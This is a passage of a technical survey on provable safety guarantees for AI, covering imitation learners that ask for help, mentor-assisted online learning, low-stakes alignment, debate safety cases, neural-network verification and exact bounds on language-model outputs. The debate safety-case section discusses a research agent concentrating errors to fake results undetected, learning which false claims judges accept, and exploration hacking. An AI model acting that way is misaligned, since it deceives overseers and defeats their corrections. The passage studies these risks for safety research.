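- For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the group gives to that action, and it acts with those probabilities.
- The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

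Suppose one leading hypothesis puts the pharmacist's chance of answering a question at 70% and of referring it at 30%, while another puts both at 50%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it answers 50% of the time, refers 30% of the time and asks the pharmacist the remaining 20%. If the first hypothesis is true, the total chance of a referral is 30% plus 20% of 30%, or 36%, which is 1.2 times the pharmacist's own rate. In general, if the true hypothesis is in the group and the imitator asks with probability θ, no action becomes more than 1 + θ times as likely as under the demonstrator. Over many rounds these factors multiply, so a limit on θ also limits how much more likely a bad event can become. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the true hypothesis gives it probability zero, so the imitator never takes it either.

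Write w for the prior weight of the true hypothesis and |A| for the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true hypothesis stays in the leading group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, and that

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{\,3}\Big]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking tends to zero, although the requests may never stop. Another theorem gives an upper limit on the probability of any event under the imitator, such as a customer receiving a lethal dose. The limit holds while the truth stays in the leading group, and it tends to zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator tends to zero.

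In the paper's toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator starts with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

The theorems guarantee far less than this performance. For the toy example, the right-hand side of the inequality is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem about bad events is looser still, since even for a single step it gives a limit below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10 to the power of minus 26 quadrillion. The bounds are this loose mainly because α has to be smaller than w. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴, and doubling the number of equally weighted hypotheses multiplies it by 16.

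Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and don't know whether it can be improved. They suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, then using the resulting posterior as the prior. If models holding half of the remaining weight predict each action wrongly, 20 actions could raise the truth's weight from one in a million to a substantial share. This helps a lot, but the bound remains impractical. With w = 0.5, two actions and a 5% chance that the truth leaves the group, the limit is about eight million.

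The truth must also be among the learner's hypotheses, which Cohen and colleagues consider infeasible in many contexts. They think a good approximation would plausibly be enough, but have not proved it. The result on bad events also assumes that the environment responds only to the action, not to who chose it. This assumption would fail if customers were more careless with a chatbot than with a pharmacist.

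### Errors that cannot be undone

In most online learning theory, a learner can try everything once because it can make up for early losses later. If one untried action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanent ruin, a learner without help cannot tell them apart.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give the agent a mentor. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs. They replace Bayesian inference, which is intractable in complex environments, with an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x lowers the payoff, compared with the mentor's action for x, by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

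This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other has a chance of catastrophe of up to one in 20,000. Nothing learned in one section helps in another. If the agent faces a million random situations and asks 1,000 times, it has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. About half of its guesses are wrong, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor is always safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose rate of asking tends to zero, there are cases in which catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

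The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated. The agent follows a weighted vote over the policies in the class, but asks the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every past one in which the mentor chose the proposed action. The vote limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the rate of asking and the total extra chance of catastrophe tend to zero as the planned number of rounds T grows.

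Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to earn rewards in a world they can permanently change. They define regret as the gap between the agent's rewards and those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier definitions compare the two only in situations the agent has reached, so an agent that has already ruined everything counts as optimal from then on. If each situation is described by n numbers, both the regret and the number of requests for help grow like T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), apart from logarithmic factors.

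This grows only barely more slowly than T, as Plaut and colleagues acknowledge. If ten numbers describe each situation and all constants are ignored, the agent would need 10⁴⁴ rounds before the bound on its rate of asking fell to 1%. The agent must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar input. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded data would improve the rates considerably.

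Two later papers change the role of the mentor. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. The regret bound requires independent inputs from one fixed distribution, so it gives up the main advantage of online learning. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) returns to Bayesian inference, and its agent hands control to a mentor when uncertainty makes further optimisation risky. The agent's average regret against the best of several mentors tends to zero, and its own policy does not trigger any given event with a short description until a mentor has done so. The paper leaves computable approximations of this agent for future work.

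### When single errors are cheap

Another response is to use the learner only where no single error matters much. *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021) defines such a setting by ρ, the largest difference any single decision can make to total utility, assuming good decisions afterwards, and k, the number of decisions the model makes before developers can retrain it on the results. The goal is for the model's total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most a constant times ρk√T.

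If we replace an aligned model's decisions with the real model's one at a time, each replacement lowers performance by the difference in value between the two decisions at that point, given good decisions afterwards. The total shortfall is the sum of these differences. Online training reduces this sum, so correcting individual decisions could be enough. If the questions change, the model does badly for a while and then adapts.

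Refunds at the pharmacy fit this description, but advice on drug interactions doesn't, because a single wrong answer could kill someone. Even for refunds, it matters how often the model is retrained. The total loss can never exceed ρT, so a limit of ρk√T is informative only once T is larger than k² (constants aside). If the pharmacy handles two million questions a year and retrains weekly, k is about 40,000, and the limit would take about 800 years to become informative. If it retrained after every 1,000 questions, this would take six months.

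Christiano notes that low-stakes situations can still be harmful. If people cannot judge what a system is doing, thousands of small decisions can make things worse, even if none of them matters much by itself. His argument therefore assumes a good objective, and he regards finding one as the main difficulty.

### A safety case that relies on continued training

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to supply such an objective for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a developer can safely use a system for a given purpose. In a debate, two AI systems argue over an answer, and a human judge (or a model simulating one) decides who is right. Training rewards the winner, which is meant to make honest answers the best strategy even on questions too hard for the judge to settle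 alone.

The agent works in an offline data centre for, say, 12 hours, sends back a research paper and is then reset. Debates continue to score its actions during this work, and developers regularly retrain it on the scores. The sketch makes four claims:

1. Training has produced debaters that play the game nearly as well as possible.
2. Such debaters give wrong answers in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
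3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε during deployment.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

For imperfect feedback, Buhl and colleagues give a regret bound of order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T, so the bound does not guarantee that the average loss tends to zero. A steady 1% of wrong corrections had the same effect on the voting rules.

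The fourth claim depends on how many errors the agent makes in a run. Suppose it takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%, and faking a result without detection takes 50 bad actions. The agent would average 10 errors per run, and if errors were independent, the chance of 50 or more would be below one in 10¹⁸. But Buhl and colleagues allow for an agent that coordinates its errors to do as much harm as possible. Such an agent could make 50 errors in one run out of five and none in the others, with the same average. If only the average is known, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the chance of 50 or more errors in a run is at most 20%. The 0.1% error rate therefore has to hold within each run, or the average rate has to be far lower.

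The feedback could also be wrong in ways that more training doesn't fix. Random errors by judges should average out, but the agent would learn from systematic errors which false claims people accept. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case. The agent might also avoid trying certain successful strategies so that training cannot reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. The sketch needs evidence that this isn't happening, and nobody knows how to get it reliably.

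Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques. In high-stakes settings, the fourth claim fails by definition, and the third fails because correction after an error comes too late. They suggest applying the same checks to many candidate actions before the agent carries one out, but are far from confident that this will work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying finished systems at release, whereas established safety engineering manages hazards throughout a system's life. The continued training in Buhl and colleagues' sketch partly answers this criticism, but it does not address hazards that the debates fail to detect.

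### Gradient descent is neither voting nor Bayesian inference

The √T in Christiano's goal comes from a theorem about gradient descent on convex losses, which curve upwards like a bowl. Let θ_t be the parameters in round t, g_t the gradient, η the step size and θ\* the best fixed parameters. Each step changes the squared distance to θ\* as follows:

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\|^2=\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2-2\eta\,g_t\cdot(\theta_t-\theta^*)+\eta^2\|g_t\|^2$$

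For a convex loss with gradient g_t, g_t · (θ_t − θ\*) is at least as large as the regret in round t, so the step after a round with positive regret must bring the parameters closer to θ\* if the step size η is small enough. If the starting distance is D and no gradient is longer than G, summing over all T rounds and choosing the best η gives a total regret of at most DG√T. The proof fails for neural networks because the downhill direction need not lead towards θ\*.

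Christiano accepts that the bound is unproved for neural networks but expects something similar to hold. He argues that if gradient descent cannot find the best model, the fair comparison is with the best model it can find. The designers of a good alignment method would in any case have to show that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. In 2021 he considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with this view.

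Another difficulty is that training produces one model, not a vote among all the models that fit the data. If the pharmacy followed just one rule that fits all past corrections, each mistake might eliminate only that rule, and there could be a million mistakes instead of 20. *Simple online learning with consistent oracle* (2023) proves that a learner that can only request some rule consistent with the past may make 3^d mistakes for a class of Littlestone dimension d, which is 3.5 billion for d = 20. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar gap for probabilistic predictions, where error bounds are typically of order ln(1/w) for the full Bayesian average and 1/w for the single most probable hypothesis. These are worst cases, and a real network will usually learn much more from a correction. But a full vote over a large class takes too long to compute, and nobody has proved an intermediate bound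 for a large network trained in the usual way.

A practical substitute is to train several networks and ask for help when they disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite an experiment by Menda and colleagues (2019) in which this made an imitator more robust. But the guarantee depends on the true hypothesis being among those considered, and networks trained on the same data can all learn the same wrong one. Several CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level would probably all run past a coin in the middle, and they would not ask for help because they agreed.

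## Proving a network correct for every input in a region

A trained network is a fixed formula, so a developer can prove things about it. The developer chooses a region of inputs and writes a specification, a precise statement of what the output must satisfy everywhere in that region. A program called a verifier then tries to prove the specification or to find a counterexample, an input in the region that violates it. A proof gives a strict guarantee that holds without anyone correcting the network in use and under any distribution shift within the region.

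### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied this to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 GB. They were concerned about fitting the table into certified aircraft hardware, so they explored replacing it with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds) and 300 hidden neurons in six layers. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

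Earlier certification of such systems used 1.5 million simulated encounters. By the rule of three, that many simulations without a failure would support a failure rate of at most one in 500,000, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. A specification can cover a continuous range of encounters. For example, one specification requires that the network never output "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both travelling at over 950 feet per second.

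Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If we knew for each neuron whether z was positive (active) or negative (inactive), the network would be a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could determine whether it is correct for every input in the region. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of states.

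Reluplex extends the simplex method to avoid most of these combinations. It treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU rule, and repairs violations as it finds them. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of a neuron, only after repairing that neuron five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other neurons. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix the states of all the others.

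| Specification | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 4.6 days for the 41 proofs |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
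| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample confirmed an inconsistency with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

### Why the worst case is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem of this type has solutions that are quick to check, but a fast method for finding them would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their proof converts one such problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true or false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a condition such as "a or b or not c".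 With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can evaluate this clause:

$$y = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-a-b-(1-c)\big)$$

For each of n clauses, the network computes a value y that is 1 if at least one of the clause's three parts holds and 0 otherwise. It then adds up these values. The total can reach n only if some assignment satisfies every clause, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

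But network inputs are real numbers, so the proof must also exclude values such as 0.5. Katz and colleagues add the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and require it to lie between 0 and ε. As printed, this excludes nothing, because the expression lies in that range for every x between 0 and 1. Requiring ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 instead repairs the proof. This expression equals x when x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x when x is larger, so it is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

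NP-completeness implies that every known method takes exponential time on some networks, but the networks people train may not be among them. The longest set of proofs in the table took 1.5 million splits, far fewer than 10⁹⁰.

### Propagating bounds through the layers

Most current verifiers first try a faster calculation that bounds the possible values of each neuron, layer by layer. The simplest version is interval arithmetic. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.1) for x between 0 and 1. The output equals x until x reaches 0.1 and stays at 0.1 after that, so it always lies between 0 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic bounds the first term between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.9, then subtracts the extremes to get a range of −0.9 to 1. This range is correct but very loose, because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent even though both depend on the same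 x. An output of −0.9, for example, would require x to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

Linear relaxation keeps track of x by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then for any slope λ between 0 and 1,

$$\lambda z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l)$$

In the example, the first neuron is always active, so its output is exactly x. The second has z = x − 0.1, l = −0.1 and u = 0.9, so its output is at most 0.9x. The network's output is at least x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which is never negative. Setting the slope λ to 1 gives an upper bound of x − (x − 0.1) = 0.1. Linear relaxation therefore recovers the exact range, 0 to 0.1. The slope matters because λ = 0 would give an upper bound of 1. Leading verifiers adjust the slopes by gradient ascent.

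With a wider region, the relaxation is no longer exact. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each neuron could be active or inactive, and even the best slopes give output bounds of −0.45 and 0.55. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into two cases. When x is negative, both neurons are inactive and the output is 0. When x is positive, the problem is the one already solved, and the output lies between 0 and 0.1. One split is enough here, but a large network may need millions.

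A method is sound if it never certifies a false claim. Bound propagation is sound but may end without an answer if its bounds are too loose. Adding branch-and-bound makes it complete, meaning it always reaches an answer given enough time.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of how interval bounds loosen with depth. A layer turns x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The next layer adds these two values and gets 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and gets −4 to 4. If every layer repeats the same sum and difference, the ratio of the computed range's width to the true width doubles every two layers and reaches 1,024 after 20 layers.

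Linear relaxation handles sums like these exactly, but it becomes looser at each uncertain neuron. At z = 0 the upper line lies above the true value by −ul/(u − l), or u/2 if l = −u. This error grows with the range of z and widens the ranges in the next layer, leaving more neurons there uncertain. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw this effect when they replaced linear relaxation with intervals in some intermediate layers of digit classifiers. The final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

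### The size of networks that verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. These problems include the ones for which Reluplex found no answer in 2017.

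Most of the image benchmarks concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at a given input with radius ε if changing each of the input's values by up to ε never changes the class it assigns. The radius is usually a few brightness steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs that vary | Problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
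| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Simple image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84% |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of image | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

The number of inputs that vary affects the difficulty of verification at least as much as the number of parameters. With five inputs, a verifier can also cut the input region into boxes small enough for interval arithmetic to be accurate. Cutting each input's range nine times gives 100,000 boxes. With 3,072 inputs, cutting each range just once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes, which is too many to check.

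The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. This figure is weak evidence about networks in general, because the people who propose a benchmark choose its difficulty. Nearly a third of the problems concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, while the proposers of the last benchmark in the table removed the images that a basic method could verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it is used in only 18 problems, and some of those change a single pixel. The benchmark for vision transformers, which are closest in design to language models, uses networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Qwen3.5-4B, the subject of the compression bound, has about 50,000 times as many.

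Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for tight bounds, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier for CIFAR-10 images that is right on 83.5% of test images and provably robust on 66.0% of them when each pixel value changes by at most 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network of the same design is right on 57.2% and provably robust on 35.5%. Networks trained only for accuracy get over 95% of these images right. Verification was also slow for a wider version of the first network, with 14% of the images still undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

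Vorobyov and Ilyushin address another limit, the memory of a single graphics processor. They computed bounds for a network with one hidden layer and about a billion weights, which took 26.8 GB on one processor, or 13.5 GB on each of two. The test measured memory use and proved nothing useful about the network. In branch-and-bound, most of the memory holds the adjustable slopes of the relaxation for all the subproblems in progress. A network with 1.5 MB of weights needed about 1.5 GB for its slopes, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin's methods don't yet divide the slopes between processors.

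### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the inside of the network altogether. They add random noise to an image many times, run the classifier f on each noisy copy, and take the most common class. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. This majority vote defines a new classifier g, the smoothed one. If the top class has probability at least p_A under the noise and every other class has at most p_B, g gives the same class to every image within distance

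$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. With p_B = 1 − p_A, this is simply σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among classifiers that assign the top class to 90% of the noisy copies, the one most sensitive to a change of length r assigns that class on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the change. Moving the image by r towards the boundary reduces the share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(0.9).

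This argument doesn't depend on the size or design of f, so it applies to networks far beyond what bound propagation can handle. But the guarantee is statistical, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network. Testers instead estimate it by classifying noisy copies of the input, and use the lower Clopper–Pearson limit. With 100,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, that limit is 0.99993 even if every copy gets the same class, so R can't exceed about 3.8σ.

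The guarantee also covers only g, not the original network, which may still misclassify an image that someone has slightly altered. To use g, a developer must run f many times for every image, and because the number of runs is finite, the vote can occasionally give the wrong result. The noise makes images harder to recognise.

In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini and colleagues, 2022) reached 71% for the same length by placing a denoising model in front of an ordinary classifier. A change of this length is still tiny, since spreading it evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image changes each value by a third of one brightness step.

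### Robustness as a substitute for the right answer

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, explains why so many specifications concern small changes to an input. Proving that a classifier recognises dogs would require a formula stating which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and anyone who had that formula would probably not need the network. Local robustness can be specified with only an image whose class is known: the network must assign the same class to all nearby images.

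Such a proof covers very little of the intended objective. Another photograph of the same dog from a different angle lies far outside the region. One VNN-COMP benchmark does consider camera movement, but only of about a hundredth of a millimetre. If the known image is mislabelled, the proof certifies the wrong answer for the whole region. A new image needs its own proof, which can show that the classifier's answer is stable but not that it is right. The 66.0% for CIFAR-10 is therefore an ordinary test result. For new images from the same source, Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 test images gives a lower limit of about 65%, with 95% confidence.

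For text, the right answer can change with a single character. The pharmacy's assistant should not give the same answer about 5 mg and 50 mg of a medicine. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers wrote variations of each sentence and used a language model to convert them into points in a 30-dimensional space. A verifier then checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains these points. But the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the points. A new paraphrase can fall outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning can fall inside it. (For a model that writes text, one would want to verify the probabilities of its answers, which calls for other methods.)

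Specifications are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu, but they can still be wrong. One ACAS Xu specification required that the advisory "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Even proving that the advisories meet a correct specification would not prove that aircraft following them will avoid a collision, because that also depends on how the aircraft move. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks include the motion of the controlled machine, but in one of them a small neural network stands in for the physics of a drone, so how well the proof applies to the real drone depends on how accurate that approximation is.

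### Proofs about real numbers, networks on real computers

Most verification algorithms treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round the result of each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. If the proved property holds only by a narrow margin, rounding can break it. One remedy is to prove, for the exact version of the network that will be used, that the property holds by a margin larger than any possible rounding error.

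Rounding also affects the verifier. Reluplex measures its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculates its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence without guaranteeing soundness. In earlier VNN-COMP editions, the organisers allowed counterexamples to violate the specification slightly, so one tool could prove a property that another refuted, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly, and a fixed program on a fixed type of processor computes the output. If that output misses the condition by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claims a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule of this kind can settle borderline cases independently of the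 software and hardware.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or without a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. A false proof is harder to detect than an invalid counterexample, because it is found only if another tool produces a counterexample or the right answer is known in advance. The entrant SobolBox reports a property as proved when a search from sampled points finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, but the tool received credit for 115 of them on ACAS Xu without a penalty. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, and its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. Users would not have to trust a verifier as much if it also produced a proof that a much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues hope to require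 such proofs in the long term.

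## Exact bounds on a language model's answers to one prompt

A language model chooses its words at random, so it is usually impossible to prove that it always answers correctly. Almost every text has some small probability, including lethal advice. One can instead try to prove a limit on the probability of a bad answer. This is feasible for a single prompt, because the probability of a whole answer s, made up of the tokens t₁ to t_m, is the product of the network's next-token probabilities:

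$$\mu(s)=\prod_{i=1}^{m}P(t_i\mid \text{prompt},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses these products to calculate strict lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's answer passes a checker. The checker can be any deterministic program that passes or fails a finished answer.

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant, "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" The possible answers form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and one run of the network (a forward pass) gives the probabilities of all the branches at one point. "No" has probability 0.7 and passes the checker. "Yes" has probability 0.2 and fails. All other answers share the remaining 0.1, and nobody has looked at them yet. If they all fail, the pass probability is 0.7, and if they all pass, it is 0.8. In general,

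$$\sum_{\text{finished, passed}}\mu(s)\;\le\;P(\text{pass})\;\le\;\sum_{\text{finished, passed}}\mu(s)+\sum_{\text{unresolved}}\mu(s)$$

If the program then finds that "Ask your pharmacist" has probability 0.06 and passes, the bounds become 0.76 and 0.80. Further search can only bring the bounds closer together, and they are valid whenever the search stops. They have no failure probability δ because they are sums of known probabilities, not estimates from a sample.

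### Searching from the most probable answer down

BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved branch next, and it stops when every unresolved branch has a probability of at most ε, a tolerance that the user sets. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search of the tree reaches this point in fewer forward passes. Any search has to expand every unfinished answer with a probability above ε to get there. An answer's probability can't rise as it gets longer, so every beginning of such an answer is also above ε. BEAVER therefore expands all of these before anything less probable, and then it stops. There are fewer than 1/ε of them at any given length, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With ε = 0.001 and answers of up to 32 tokens, the search needs fewer than 32,000 forward passes.

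The theorem concerns the largest unresolved branch, not the gap between the two bounds. Suppose one unfinished answer has probability 0.5 and leads to a thousand equally likely endings, while another has probability 0.4 and ends at the next token. BEAVER expands the first, although expanding the second would narrow the gap by 0.4. The gap can also stay wide after the search reaches its tolerance, because many small branches can add up to a large total probability. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried a rule that favours parts of the tree where the search has already found failures. This rule left 122 of 300 coding prompts undecided for one model, compared with 143 for BEAVER, but used 30% more forward passes.

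### Results on five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts each:

- Email addresses: the prompt gives five people's names and addresses, then a sixth name. An answer fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from a public collection of the Enron company's emails.
- Insecure code: the model continues a C or C++ program. An answer fails if it matches a known insecure pattern.
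- Toxic text: the model continues a provocative sentence. An answer fails if a classifier called Detoxify gives it, or any beginning of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

Answers could be up to 16 tokens long in the first task and 32 in the others. The budget per prompt was 500 forward passes for email addresses (ε = 0.01) and 2,500 for the other tasks (ε = 0.001). A prompt counts as safe if the pass probability is at least 90% and as risky if it is lower. If the two bounds lie on different sides of 90%, the prompt remains undecided. The table combines the results for all five models.

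| Task | Certified risky | Certified safe | Undecided | Average forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 51% | 43% | 6% | 19 |
| Insecure code | 39% | 14% | 46% | 1,139 |
| Toxic text | 65% | 15% | 21% | 538 |

The models differed most on toxic text. BEAVER certified 142 of the 300 prompts as safe for Qwen3-4B and none for Qwen2.5-14B. It left 0% to 17% of prompts undecided for email addresses, 40% to 54% for code and 6% to 44% for toxic text.

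Few prompts were certified safe, partly because the prompts were designed to provoke failures and partly because safety is harder to prove. The search can certify a prompt as risky once it finds failures with a total probability above 10%, but to certify it as safe, it has to find finished, passing answers with a total probability of at least 90%. Failures can also be found before an answer is finished. If an answer begins with an insult, every continuation fails the toxicity check, so the search can skip them all. It can't skip the continuations of a polite beginning, because an insult may come later.

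Even the prompts certified as safe may fail one time in ten, which is far too often for advice about medicines. To certify a limit of one in 1,000, the search would have to find passing answers with a total probability of 99.9%. It usually can't do this with the settings in these experiments, because it saves computation by ignoring very improbable tokens and counting their probability as unresolved. On average, this left 2.4% of the probability unresolved for code and 1.8% for toxic text.

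### Is exactness worth the cost?

The paper compares BEAVER with another strict method, which draws answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxic text, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified 1.2 times as many. On email addresses, the counts were nearly equal, but the sampling method needed 13 times as many forward passes. Drawing the same answer again doesn't tighten the sampling method's bounds, and a toxic answer lowers its upper bound only by that answer's probability. BEAVER can discard the whole branch, which probably explains much of its advantage on toxic text.

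An ordinary statistical test would have been a much stronger baseline for BEAVER. On the average toxicity prompt, at least 68% of Gemma-3-12B's answers failed. If the pass probability were 90%, a tester who sampled ten answers would see seven or more failures only about once in 110,000 tests. Sampling ten answers takes at most 320 forward passes, while BEAVER used 595 on average for this model. If 29 sampled answers all pass, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the pass probability is at least 90%, using at most 928 forward passes. Such a test could probably have decided many of the coding prompts that BEAVER left undecided.

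Exact bounds are therefore most attractive when a few short answers carry most of the probability. For email addresses, BEAVER needed 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt, hardly more than it takes to write one or two answers, and left an average gap of at most 4.3 percentage points. Another advantage is that anyone with the weights can recompute the bounds. (The results still vary a little. Two runs with the same settings classified 3 to 6 of 300 prompts differently, because the probabilities that the model's server returned were not exactly the same each time.)

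An exact search can also find failures that are too rare for sampling. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but only for harmful answers. They prioritize branches that are probable and that produce activity inside the network similar to that of known harmful answers. They then add up the exact probabilities of the harmful branches they find, so the total is a valid lower bound on the probability of harm even if these priorities are misleading. They asked Llama-3.2-3B for the ingredients of an explosive and allowed 1,000 tokens of computation. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, while their search proved that the probability of one was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷.

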